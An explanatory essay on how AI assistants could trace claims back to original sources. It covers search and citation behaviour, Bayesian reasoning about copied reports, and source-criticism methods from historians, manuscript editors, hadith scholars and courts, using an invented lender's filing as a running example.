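# Teaching AI assistants to trace claims back to their original source

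## What it means to trace a claim to its origin

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web, writing a reply from the pages they find and linking to some of them. Much of what they find repeats earlier sources. After a court ruling, company statement or research paper is published, news agencies, newspapers, blogs and aggregators repeat it, often word for word and sometimes with mistakes. Tracing a claim means working back through these repetitions to the document where it began.

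An invented case shows the difficulty. A lender, Marlbeck Savings, tells its financial regulator that it expects to lose $41 million on bad loans, and the regulator publishes the filing online. A news agency reports on the filing, and forty newspapers print the agency's story, most without changes and a few without the last paragraphs. A writer at a finance website then rewrites the story and swaps two digits, so the loss becomes $14 million. When someone asks an assistant how much Marlbeck expects to lose, it answers "$14 million" and links to the finance website.

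### The terms

The *origin* of a claim is the document, observation or report in which it first entered the public record. The origin of Marlbeck's disclosure is the filing, which is also a *primary source*, a record made by a participant, witness or issuing body. Datasets, transcripts and research papers are other examples of primary sources. The agency's story is a *secondary source*, a work that reports, interprets or combines primary sources.

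Whether a document counts as a primary source depends on what someone wants to learn from it. PROV-DM, a 2013 vocabulary from the web standards consortium W3C for recording where documents and data come from, therefore treats "primary source" as a relation between two documents. A person or body with direct experience of the topic must have produced the source at the time, without hindsight. Marlbeck's filing is a primary source for what the lender told its regulator. For how many loans will actually go bad, the filing is an interested party's estimate, and the loan records would be better evidence.

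*Original reporting* is journalism in which reporters gather the facts themselves. An agency reporter who only summarised the filing did no original reporting. If the reporter had also called former loan officers and learned that managers knew of the losses a year earlier, the story would be original reporting and the origin of that new claim, though still not a primary source for what went on inside the lender. The distinction is blurry in practice. In *Elevating original reporting in Search*, a statement on how it ranks news, Google asks the people who rate its search results to reward articles with information "that would not otherwise have been known", and concedes that no absolute definition of original reporting exists.

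The forty newspaper versions are *copies*, reports that repeat an earlier one word for word or with light edits. The finance website's article is a *rewrite*, which repeats the content of an earlier report in new words without gathering new information. Together with the agency's story, they form a 42-report *copy chain*, a group of reports linked as copies or rewrites of one another. Such copying is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked nearly one in five of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet.

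*Independent sources* gather their information separately, so each can confirm or contradict the others. All 42 articles rest on one filing, so a reader who has read them all has still heard from only one source. An auditor who went through Marlbeck's loan book would be an independent source, but another newspaper repeating the filing would not. El-Haj (2026), in *Arabic Financial NLP*, works through a similar invented disclosure. If ten news articles repeat a company's explanation unchanged, a study of how far the explanation spread should count all ten, but a study of how many people reached it independently should not.

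### Origin, support and truth

Suppose the assistant had answered "$41 million" and linked to one of the forty newspapers. The link would have *citation support*, meaning that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it, but the page would not be the origin of the figure. The link to the finance website also has citation support, because $14 million is the figure printed there, even though the answer is wrong.

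The reverse failure also occurs. An assistant could answer "$14 million" and link to the original filing, which contradicts that figure. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a source link may not support the statement beside it, and *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) also points to citations that misrepresent the source material.

Reaching the origin does not settle whether the claim is true. If Marlbeck's managers hid half of their bad loans, the filing, the agency's story and the forty copies would all agree and all be wrong. El-Haj makes the same point about computer files. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that nobody has altered a report, but not that the institution's claims in it are accurate. Finding the origin does give readers somewhere to check. W3C says secondary sources should refer back to the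 primary sources behind them so that readers can investigate their reliability.

Errors can enter a claim as it is repeated, which complicates the search. The $14 million figure first appeared on the finance website, so an assistant that looked only for the earliest page with that number would stop there and report that it had found the source. To reach the filing, it has to trace Marlbeck's disclosure rather than the number, and compare the figures along the way.

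Research on AI citations has concentrated on whether sources support an assistant's statements. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the usual method, in which researchers map each statement in an answer to one or more cited passages, then measure how many statements have a citation and whether the passages are sufficient support. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that such research usually takes each source as given. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap while studying attacks in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*. Anyone can publish on the web, so an assistant that faithfully reflects its sources will repeat any falsehood planted in them, and tests of faithfulness don't assess which sources it should have picked. The answer "$14 million", with its link to the finance website, would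 get full marks on such a test.

### From question to citation

Developers train the language model inside an assistant on a vast body of text, and the model can reproduce part of what it learned without looking anything up. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current, changing or unfamiliar information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. A direct answer comes with no web page, so the reader has no link to follow back to a filing. Recalled information also appears in answers that involve a search. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), a study of answers to commercial questions, found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand.

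If the model searches, it writes its own query. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured these queries by recording the data that ChatGPT's servers stream back during a reply. In 1,600 runs with GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, ChatGPT never searched for the user's question exactly as typed. When the question was in Chinese, ChatGPT searched only in English in about 70% of runs, which is a poor way to start looking for an origin published in Chinese. Training also shapes the query. Chen and Koudas switched off search and asked the model behind ChatGPT which brands it would recommend for each question. ChatGPT later included those brands in its searches in 67% of cases, and other brands in 11%.

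The search can return only what is in the index, a stored catalogue of pages that automated programs called crawlers have downloaded. The original source may be missing because it is *not indexed*. OpenAI explains in its guidance for advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately if a site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages such programs may visit, forbids access, and that many sites also run bot-blocking services. The source may also be *paywalled*. A newspaper that spent months on an investigation may show crawlers only the opening lines, while free rewrites of the same story are open in full. Official filings can be hard to use because many are scanned images or PDFs that software reads badly. *DUET* (2026), a paper about one AI agent that solves tasks and another that grades the results, includes an instruction to look for a readable form of the same disclosure, such as an HTML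 version of the filing, and never to silently cite a document that would not open.

The original source can also rank below other pages in the search results, which can make an assistant less likely to cite it. Chen and Koudas asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 651 questions about home internet service with web search turned on. The model cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Position itself explains part of this difference. When they showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and in 43% if it came last.

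The ranking had some tendency to favour pages close in meaning to the query, although text matching explained little of the order overall. That tendency puts a filing headed with a form number at a disadvantage against an article headlined "How much will Marlbeck lose on bad loans?" Google acknowledges that notable original news stories attract follow-up coverage and do not always stay prominent for long, and says it has adjusted its ranking to keep them visible longer. Bias can also favour the source. At equal rank, the model in Chen and Koudas's replay was more likely to cite a company's own pages than other sites.

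An assistant may also see the original source in its search results but not open it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three web search actions: running a search, opening a page and finding text within a page. Only the company's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, can do the last two. Its other models have to write from the text the search returns.

This stage deserves more attention because tracing usually takes a second search. The finance website's article may well mention that the figure comes from a regulatory filing, but the assistant then has to search for the filing, and fast models seldom do. Jiang and colleagues saw more than one round of searching in 3.8% of the GPT-5.5 Instant runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, searched again in 71% of its runs, and over half of its later queries were restricted to a particular website, much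 as a person might go straight to the regulator's site. But the size of Marlbeck's expected loss is a plain factual question, and on questions of that type GPT-5.4 Thinking searched again in only 11% of runs.

Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links, and the origin can be *left uncited*. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the full list of addresses the model consulted from the inline citations, which show only the most relevant ones. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main pages per run and cited six or seven, counting supporting pages that ChatGPT does not display separately. In Chen and Koudas's replay, the model consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 cited addresses in that replay came from the model's own searches, so a filing that the searches miss has no chance of being linked.

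The links also don't record what shaped the answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. For example, an assistant could take its number from the rewrite but link to the filing.

A system can go through this whole sequence without checking where a claim began. The sample response in Anthropic's guide gives the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and cites his Wikipedia article. The article supports the date, which is enough for most readers, but the date originally came from somewhere else.

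### Changing what the model does

Developers can tell a model in writing to prefer primary sources, as the instructions in *DUET* do. They can also train it further. *Fine-tuning* does this with chosen examples, such as a few thousand answers that cite a filing rather than a rewrite of it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training adjusts the model towards higher-scoring outputs. *ClueFlow* (2026) applies this to a searching model and tries to credit the particular search or page visit that supplied the evidence for a correct answer.

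Researchers often leave the scoring to an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether a claim is true or an output is good. Metales and colleagues showed their judges a claim, usually with some news reports, and had them answer True or False. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a judge a series of narrower checks, including whether each core claim links to a real document on the same subject. An answer that overstates its source passes this check, since a later one is supposed to catch the overstatement. A link to the finance website would pass too. If a judge cannot tell a filing from a rewrite, training a model on its scores won't teach the model to tell them apart.

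### Two questions

The simplest argument for having assistants prefer original sources is that one look at the filing would have exposed the $14 million error. But filings are long, technical and written by interested parties, and a good secondary source may put the figure in context or show that the company lied. Extra searches also take time and cost money. Leaving the tracing to readers, who have the links, may not work. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 26 researchers used an interface that marked which statements in a model's answers lacked support in the source papers. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but still relied on its text about as much.

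How to get an assistant to find a claim's origin depends on at which step the origin is lost. Fine-tuning a model to favour regulatory filings will not help if the regulator's site blocks the crawler. But if the filing is in the index and the model stops after one search, training might be enough.

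## Theory: how much a copy adds to the evidence

Suppose the agency reporter did call Marlbeck's former loan officers, and wrote that managers knew about the losses a year before they told the regulator. Forty newspapers print the story. A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how strongly the forty printings support the claim that the managers knew.

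### The odds calculation

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean that a claim has one chance of being true for every four of being false, which is a probability of 0.20. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

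Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the managers knew, and the agency would run such a story with probability 0.8 if they knew and 0.2 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the agency's report brings the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. If two other equally reliable newsrooms had each found and questioned their own loan officers and reported the same story, the reader would multiply the starting odds by 4 three times, giving 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

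If a newspaper's editors print whatever the agency sends, they would have printed this story whether or not the managers knew. So once the reader has counted the agency's report, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability stays at 0.50 whether there are two such blind copies or forty.

Most editors are less passive than this. Suppose an editor reads agency stories with some care, perhaps calls a contact, and prints 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Each printing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and two printings raise the probability that the story is true from 0.50 to 0.69.

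| What the reader has seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One report and two blind copies | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One report and two partly checked copies | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

It would take seven of these editors to match the two extra newsrooms.

The multiplication holds only if the editors check separately. Forty of them would give odds of 11 million to one, which is absurd for a story that rests on one reporter's phone calls. If they all rang the same press officer, they made one check between them. The reader also sees only the newspapers that ran the story. An editor who received it and dropped it is evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, so one drop more than cancels three printings. A web search returns the printings and not the drops. (Whether language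 models discount copies at all is a question for experiments.)

### Why agreement is strong evidence

Agreement between separate reports is strong evidence because people who are wrong seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the effect for two witnesses in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws a number from an urn containing a hundred. Two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both say it was number 2. If both are lying, they happened to pick the same one of the 99 wrong numbers, so the probability that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080. If the urn held only two numbers, two lying witnesses would always name the same one, and the probability would drop to 21 in 22.

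Laplace assumed that the witnesses have no "secret agreement". If the second witness only repeats the first, the same calculation gives a 0.9 probability that the report is true, which equals the first witness's truthfulness, however many numbers the urn holds. Truth and copying are therefore both good explanations for exact agreement on an unusual detail, and the agreement alone can't show which is right.

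Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave the subject its modern form in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), which adds the reader's doubt about whether the witnesses are reliable. In their model, a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Witnesses are independent if each one's report depends only on the fact and that witness's reliability.

In this model, two agreeing reports from one doubtful source are sometimes stronger evidence than one report each from two doubtful sources. Suppose each source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, answers at random, saying yes one time in five. A yes from each of two sources has a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.1. Two yeses from a single source have a ratio of about 7.3, because a source answering at random would probably have contradicted itself. But the second answer must be fresh, as when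 a technician reruns a laboratory test. The effect doesn't apply to a blind reprint, which has no chance to contradict the story it came from.

### Does a dependent opinion ever count?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a novice who finds experts on both sides of a question shouldn't automatically side with the larger group. His example is a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. However many followers there are, their agreement gives the novice no more reason to believe those opinions than the guru's word alone.

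The proof uses likelihood ratios. Call the guru X and a second believer Y. The ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by this fraction:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and has no effect. The fraction is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds to the evidence only if the fraction is above 1. This can happen if Y reached the belief independently of X, such as by seeing the event, or if Y heard X's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. The editor who partly checks a claim is an example of the second case. Historians' rule against counting derivative copies as separate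 witnesses has the same basis.

Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested that a novice could assume independence until they find some reason to doubt it. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share an outside influence, even if they haven't influenced each other. His answer seems even stronger for news, where copying is so common.

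David Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2007). According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he argues that someone who has heard a weather forecast gains some evidence when they learn that sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on the forecast too, because those people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

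Jennifer Lackey reached a similar view in 2013. According to Alves and Posselt, Lackey distinguishes people who merely repeat a source from people who assess its reliability, stay alert for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. For Lackey, agreement from the second group adds evidence, even if their belief rests wholly on the source. Lackey accepts that people who merely repeat a source add nothing, but argues that this is because they are too irrational to qualify as experts.

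The effect that Coady describes is real but limited. Suppose the reader can't tell whether the agency is careful or careless and thinks each equally likely. Either kind would run the Marlbeck story with probability 0.8 if it were true. If it were false, a careful agency would run it with probability 0.1 and a careless one with 0.3, so the likelihood ratio of the agency's report is still 4. Now suppose the story is reprinted by a newspaper whose editors look into agencies before using them. They would take stories from a careful agency with probability 0.9 and from a careless one with probability 0.3. The reprint raises the probability that the story is true from 0.50 to 0.57, although nobody at the newspaper checked it. More such newspapers would raise it further, but never past 0.67, the probability that a report from an agency known to be careful would give.

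Goldman's fraction in this example is 0.60/0.45, which is greater than 1, so the editors are not non-discriminating reflectors and the proof still holds. The remaining disagreement is about how many real repeaters are like these editors.

Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), offers a test that handles most of these cases. One opinion depends completely on another if an observer who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty, in which case the two count as one. Suppose a student copies a neighbour's exam answer after judging that the neighbour is good at logic. If the observer didn't know how that judgment would turn out, the copying reveals the judgment and adds evidence. If the observer already knew, the judgment still counts in the neighbour's favour, but the copying adds nothing. Similarly, newspaper editors pick an agency once and then print its stories for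 years. Their choice is some evidence about the agency, but a later reprint adds no evidence for a reader who knows of the arrangement.

Barnett also shows that sources can be dependent without copying each other. Suppose millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person uses head movements, which are equally reliable, and gets the opposite answer. The millions are all rational and may never have met, but because they share one method, the chicken is still equally likely to be male or female. Likewise, if forty reporters each read "$41 million" in Marlbeck's filing, they count as one source on what the lender will really lose, even though none of them copied another.

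Independence is not valuable in itself, though. Finnur Dellsén published a proof in 2020 that agreement is a better sign of truth when the experts are more independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, traces the result to one assumption, that a less independent group agrees no more often than a more independent one when the hypothesis is true. Less independent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. The opposite assumption reverses the result. Two experts who talk may rule out an alternative that neither could have excluded alone. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a group agrees on truths than on falsehoods, and a newsroom where colleagues argue over a story might do well by that measure.

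### What a chain of retellings loses

So far every copy has been faithful. Now let each retelling reverse a yes-or-no claim with probability *e*, so that "managers knew" becomes "managers did not know". If the current version matches the first with probability *p*, the next one matches with probability *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, since a second reversal undoes the first. Each step shrinks the distance between *p* and one half by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. After *k* retellings,

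probability of a match = (1 + (1 − 2*e*)ᵏ) / 2

With *e* at 0.05, the probability falls to 0.80 after five retellings and to 0.56 after twenty, which is little better than a coin toss. The probability is lower for numbers, because a second error hardly ever restores the original. It is close to (1 − *e*)ᵏ, or 0.77 after five retellings.

The clergyman George Hooper used that simpler rule in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an essay published anonymously in 1699. If one reporter gives five sixths of certainty, a second who repeats the report gives five sixths of that. At a credibility of 100/106 per reporter, certainty shrinks just as the present value of a future payment does at 6% interest, and by the twelfth reporter the report is as likely to be false as true. Hooper gave written copies a higher credibility, 100/101 each, so certainty takes about seventy copyings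 to fall to a half. Since each copy might last a century, he reasoned that a written tradition could stay credible for 7,000 years.

For witnesses who testify side by side, Hooper assumed that each one removes five sixths of the remaining doubt, so two witnesses give odds of 35 to 1 that their testimony is true. This is a little too high. If each witness is right five times in six on a yes-or-no question and the odds start even, Bayes' rule gives 25 to 1, because their agreement rules out the cases in which only one of them is wrong.

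Hooper then combined the two rules. If ten separate lines of transmission agree, and the credibility of each has fallen to one half, the combined probability is 1,023/1,024. That is a reasonable estimate of how likely it is that the first document contained the claim. If ten people each copied Marlbeck's filing separately and all have "$41 million", the filing almost certainly reads "$41 million". Their agreement doesn't establish that the figure is true, because all ten copied the same filing.

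These calculations were closely connected to religion. The clergyman Edmund Gibson sent the essay to Hans Sloane, editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, with a letter complaining that a recent article in the journal gave an advantage to deists and atheists. In the same year the mathematician John Craig published a calculation of how the evidence for the Gospels fades. According to MacTutor's *Craig, John*, an entry in an online history of mathematics, Craig held that evidence weakens with time, distance and the number of people who pass a report on, and strengthens with more witnesses and more independent communications.

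Craig concluded that the evidence would reach zero in the year 3144. His method was better than that date suggests. MacTutor's *John Craig* quotes the historian Stephen Stigler, who interprets Craig's "probability" as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. On that scale, independent testimonies add up, which is equivalent to the odds calculation.

### When tracing is worth its cost

Barnett remarks that an original can still help someone who already has a photocopy, while a photocopy doesn't help someone who has the original. This is the basic reason for tracing a claim to its source. This reasoning assumes the original is the better version, which isn't always true.

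Retelling can remove errors as well as add them. Coady argues that people drop implausible rumours and pass on plausible ones, so a rumour normally deserves more belief as it spreads. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, objects that a group finds a false rumour plausible if it suits the group's prejudices, as the blood libel against Jews did in medieval Europe. But Alexandra accepts research finding that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, some of them know the facts, and they know whom not to trust.

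The chain can be adjusted to allow for retellings that correct errors. If each retelling has a 0.05 probability of making a correct yes-or-no claim wrong and a 0.30 probability of correcting a wrong one, accuracy drifts towards 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, whatever the accuracy of the origin. After five retellings, claims from an origin that is right 70% of the time are 84% accurate, and claims from one that is right 95% of the time are 87% accurate, so careful retelling can improve on a poor origin but make claims from a good one less reliable. If Marlbeck files a correction a week later, the first filing is still the origin of the old figure, but it is the wrong document to cite for the current one.

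An origin may also be biased. Laplace gives the example of a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. If the witness has no motive to favour 79, the announcement is right with probability 0.9. If the witness has bet on 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 0.075, and faithful copies of the claim don't raise it. Tracing the claim at least identifies the witness, so the reader can allow for the bias. The reader can't do that if a rewrite has dropped the words "the company said".

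The cost of the search can now go into the sum. Let a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question cost *L* and a search for the origin cost *C*. The search succeeds with probability *f*, the version in hand contradicts the origin with probability *m*, and the origin is right with probability *t*. Assume that errors in retelling have nothing to do with the truth, and that whoever finds the origin adopts its answer. If the two versions agree, the search has changed nothing. If they disagree, switching to the origin raises the probability of being right from 1 − *t* to *t*. Tracing therefore pays when

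*f* × *m* × (2*t* − 1) × *L* > *C*

Suppose a search finds the origin 80% of the time and the origin is right 90% of the time. After five retellings at an error rate of 0.05, *m* is about 0.20, and tracing is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake would be more than about eight times the burden of the search. After a single retelling, the harm has to be 31 times the burden. If the origin is right only half the time, tracing has no benefit, and if it is right less often than that, a person who trusts it is worse off for having found it.

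Tracing also shows how many sources there really are, which can matter even if every copy is perfect. Suppose the odds that the managers knew are again 1 to 4, and three newspapers report that they did. Before seeing the reports, the reader thought such newspapers were equally likely to work separately or to all print one agency's story. Three matching reports are more likely if the newspapers copied, so the probability of copying rises to about 0.75, and the probability that the managers knew is now 0.61. Tracing will raise that probability to 0.94 if the newspapers worked separately, or lower it to 0.50 if they all printed the agency's story.

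Suppose the reader is an investor who gains $1,000 by selling if the story is true and loses $3,000 by selling if it is false. Selling makes sense only if the probability that the story is true is above 0.75. Without tracing, the probability is below that, so the investor does not sell. About one time in four, tracing shows that the reports are independent, and selling then has an expected gain of $765. The search is therefore worth up to $194. An investor whose threshold for selling was 0.40 or 0.97 would make the same decision whatever the search found, and so should not pay for it.

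## Professional norms: how historians, courts, fact-checkers and encyclopedias rank sources

Historians, judges and reporters follow working rules about when to go back to an original source and when someone else's account will do. They rarely calculate likelihood ratios. Developers could write similar rules into an assistant's instructions, though the rules differ between professions. Historians and courts usually prefer the original document, while Wikipedia editors and doctors usually prefer a good summary.

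### Where a document came from, and whether to believe it

In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke published a history of Europe around 1500, with a separate volume on the earlier historians of the period. One of the historians he mainly criticized was Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman whom later writers treated as a witness because he had lived through the wars he described. Ranke compared Guicciardini's text with other books of the time and found that much of it came from them.

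Ernst Bernheim set out this kind of work in an 1889 textbook. He separated remains, which events leave behind, from tradition, which people produce to tell others what happened. Marlbeck's ledger of unpaid loans counts as remains. Marlbeck's filing is closer to tradition, because managers wrote it for readers and could choose what to include.

The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out the whole method in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). Like Bernheim, they divide it in two. In *external criticism*, a historian establishes who wrote a document, when, where and from what sources. In *internal criticism*, the historian asks whether the author could have known the facts and would have told the truth.

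In external criticism, a signature is weak evidence of who wrote a document. Vrain-Lucas, for example, sold a French collector forged letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. Historians therefore check the handwriting, the language, the official formulas and the events the author seems to know about. They also look for passages copied from earlier works. Some of what Einhard wrote in the ninth century came from Suetonius, who had written about Roman emperors seven hundred years earlier, so those passages are not evidence about Einhard's own time. If two of three chroniclers copied the third, Langlois and Seignobos count one witness, as the odds calculation does for blind copies. They praise German and English editors who printed borrowed passages in small type and original ones in larger type. This let readers see at a glance that some celebrated chronicles were mere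 compilations.

A document of certain origin can still be wrong. Langlois and Seignobos complain that the word "authentic" describes only where a document came from but makes people reluctant to doubt its contents. Their internal criticism consists of two lists, one of reasons an author might lie and one of reasons an author might be mistaken. The first reason for lying is practical advantage, which they think applies to most official documents. Reasons for mistakes include a poor view of the event, a long delay before writing it down, and having to fill in a form about something the author did not care about.

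The historian applies these lists to each statement separately, because a document can be right on one point and wrong on the next. Marlbeck has an obvious reason to lie about its bad loans but none to lie about its address. A loss larger than investors expected is more believable than a smaller one, because admitting it hurts the lender. Langlois and Seignobos accept this kind of argument only if the historian knows what effect the author wanted. A new chief executive, for example, might exaggerate the losses to blame them on a predecessor.

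Most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general's account of his own battle rests largely on what his officers told him. The historian has to trace the statement back through each intermediary to the person who first made it, and judge that person as an observer. Langlois and Seignobos admit that historians usually can't trace a statement that far. Where a fact rests on a single statement, they want historians to write "Thucydides states" and claim nothing more. An assistant can do the same by writing "Marlbeck told its regulator".

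They also treat agreeing statements as dependent until something proves otherwise, which is the opposite of Pollock's advice to the novice. They argue that two people never describe a complicated event in the same way, so accounts that match detail for detail probably come from one observation. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are better evidence for those points. The argument doesn't apply to a simple figure, which two independent auditors could easily report in the same words. Still, assuming dependence seems a safer default for news than Pollock's advice.

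Langlois and Seignobos warn against splitting the difference when sources contradict each other. If one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer is not four and a half. Averaging the conflicting reports of Marlbeck's expected loss would likewise give the wrong figure, $27.5 million.

### The family tree of manuscripts

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes each time. The original is usually lost, so an editor who wants to recover its text has to work out which surviving manuscripts came from which.

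If two manuscripts have the same mistakes in the same places, they almost certainly share an ancestor that contained those mistakes, or one is a copy of the other, because separate scribes seldom make the same set of slips. Shared correct text is weaker evidence of a link, since both manuscripts may simply be faithful to the original.

Suppose four manuscripts survive of a chronicle that describes a raid on a river town:

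| Passage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of hostages | complete | skips a line | skips the same line | skips the same line |
| Size of the ransom | twelve pounds | missing | missing | twelve pounds |
| Name of the bridge | present | hidden by a stain | blank space | present |
| Length of the siege | nine days | nine days | nine days | missing |
| Date of the raid | missing | 3 May | 3 May | 3 May |
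| Who paid the ransom | the abbot | the bishop | the bishop | the abbot |
| Number of ships | forty | fourteen | fourteen | fourteen |

B, C and D all skip the same line of the hostage list, which leaves a broken sentence, so they must share an ancestor that lacked the line. A has the line, so it must come from elsewhere. C has a blank exactly where a stain hides the bridge's name in B, and it repeats B's other errors, so its scribe was copying B. Neither B nor D is a copy of the other, because D gives the size of the ransom, which B omits, and B gives the length of the siege, which D omits. Both must therefore descend from a lost manuscript, X. X did not come from A, because A lacks the date.

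```
lost original
├── A
└── X (lost)
    ├── B
    │   └── C
    └── D
```

The editor can now set C aside, because it adds nothing where it agrees with B, and any differences are its scribe's slips or guesses. Langlois and Seignobos discard such copies "without scruple". The one good reason to keep them is that the parent may later be damaged. If B lost a page after C's scribe had copied it, C would be the best evidence of what was on that page. A newspaper's reprint of a press release has the same value once the company deletes the release.

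The manuscripts are evenly split over who paid the ransom, with "abbot" in A and D and "bishop" in B and C. The tree shows that A and D descend from the original by separate routes, so the original almost certainly had "abbot" too, and "bishop" is a slip in B that C repeats. For the number of ships, three manuscripts have fourteen and one has forty. But B, C and D together are evidence only of what stood in X, so they count as one witness against A, and the editor has to decide on other grounds. If a later passage has forty captains dividing the silver, forty is the better reading.

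The age of a copy is no more reliable a guide to its accuracy than the number of copies that agree. Langlois and Seignobos would prefer a sixteenth-century manuscript that reproduces a good eleventh-century copy to a careless copy from the twelfth century. For the same reason, the earliest surviving web page that makes a claim is not necessarily the most accurate.

The method works badly when a scribe used two manuscripts at once and mixed their readings. The philologist Paul Maas warned that there was no remedy for this, and later editors have found it to be common. Journalists constantly do the same when they work from both an agency story and a filing. Two writers can also make the same simple error independently. Another website that prints "$14 million" for Marlbeck probably copied the finance website, but the two writers could each have swapped the digits. If both also misspelt the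 same name in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence of copying.

### Chains of transmission in hadith scholarship

Muslim scholars developed a different system for *hadiths*, which are reports of things the Prophet Muhammad said, did or silently approved. Each *hadith* consists of the text and an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. In one famous *isnad*, the jurist Malik heard the report from Nafi, who heard it from Ibn Umar, a companion of the Prophet.

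Scholars compiled biographies of the transmitters, with their dates, teachers, travels and reputations. In the classical Sunni scheme, a report is sound if the chain has no gaps, every transmitter was honest and accurate, and the report neither contradicts better-attested ones nor has a hidden defect. Langlois and Seignobos mention these Arab collections as a rare case where a historian has a list of successive guarantors to follow.

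But people could invent the chain too. In *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), Joseph Schacht argued that chains had grown backwards. A legal opinion might first circulate under a later jurist's name, then acquire a chain to one of the Prophet's companions, and finally one to the Prophet himself. On this view, the most impressive chains may be the most recent. Schacht dated a report to about the time of its "common link", the person at whom its different chains converge.

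Harald Motzki replied that a common link could be the first teacher to spread a report systematically, rather than the person who made it up. Since the 1990s, Motzki and others have compared the chains of transmission with the wording of the reports. If all the versions that supposedly passed through one student share phrases that the other versions lack, the wording supports the chain. Manuscript editors use similar comparisons to work out how copies are related, but here the chains already state a line of descent that the wording can be used to test.

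In Twelver Shia scholarship, Muhammad Asif Mohseni and others debated how the compilers of the biographies could know that someone who had died generations earlier was reliable. A judgment about a transmitter needs its own evidence, as does a reliability score for a news site.

### Courts, newsrooms and genealogists

American courts have separate rules for proving facts and for proving what a document says. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, *hearsay* is a statement made outside the current trial and offered as proof that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. To prove that Marlbeck's managers knew about the losses, a lawyer would have to call the loan officers to testify rather than give the jury a newspaper article. When one statement reports another, Rule 805 requires a separate justification for admitting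 each.

Exceptions to the hearsay rule depend on circumstances that make a statement more trustworthy, or on the lack of better evidence. Courts may admit routine business records, many public records and words blurted out in shock. A company cannot use the rule to keep out its own statements when an opponent offers them. Proving where a statement came from does not prove that it is true. Rule 902 lets a court accept a printed newspaper as genuine without a witness to vouch for it, but the story is still hearsay if someone offers it to prove what happened.

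The original-document rule (Rule 1002), often called the best evidence rule, requires the original when someone wants to prove what a document says. A photocopy is normally just as good, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. If the original has disappeared, courts accept other evidence of what it said, unless the person relying on it lost or destroyed it in bad faith. Courts also accept a summary of records too bulky to examine in the courtroom, provided that the other side can inspect them. This last exception would suit an assistant well because it allows a summary but keeps the originals available for checking.

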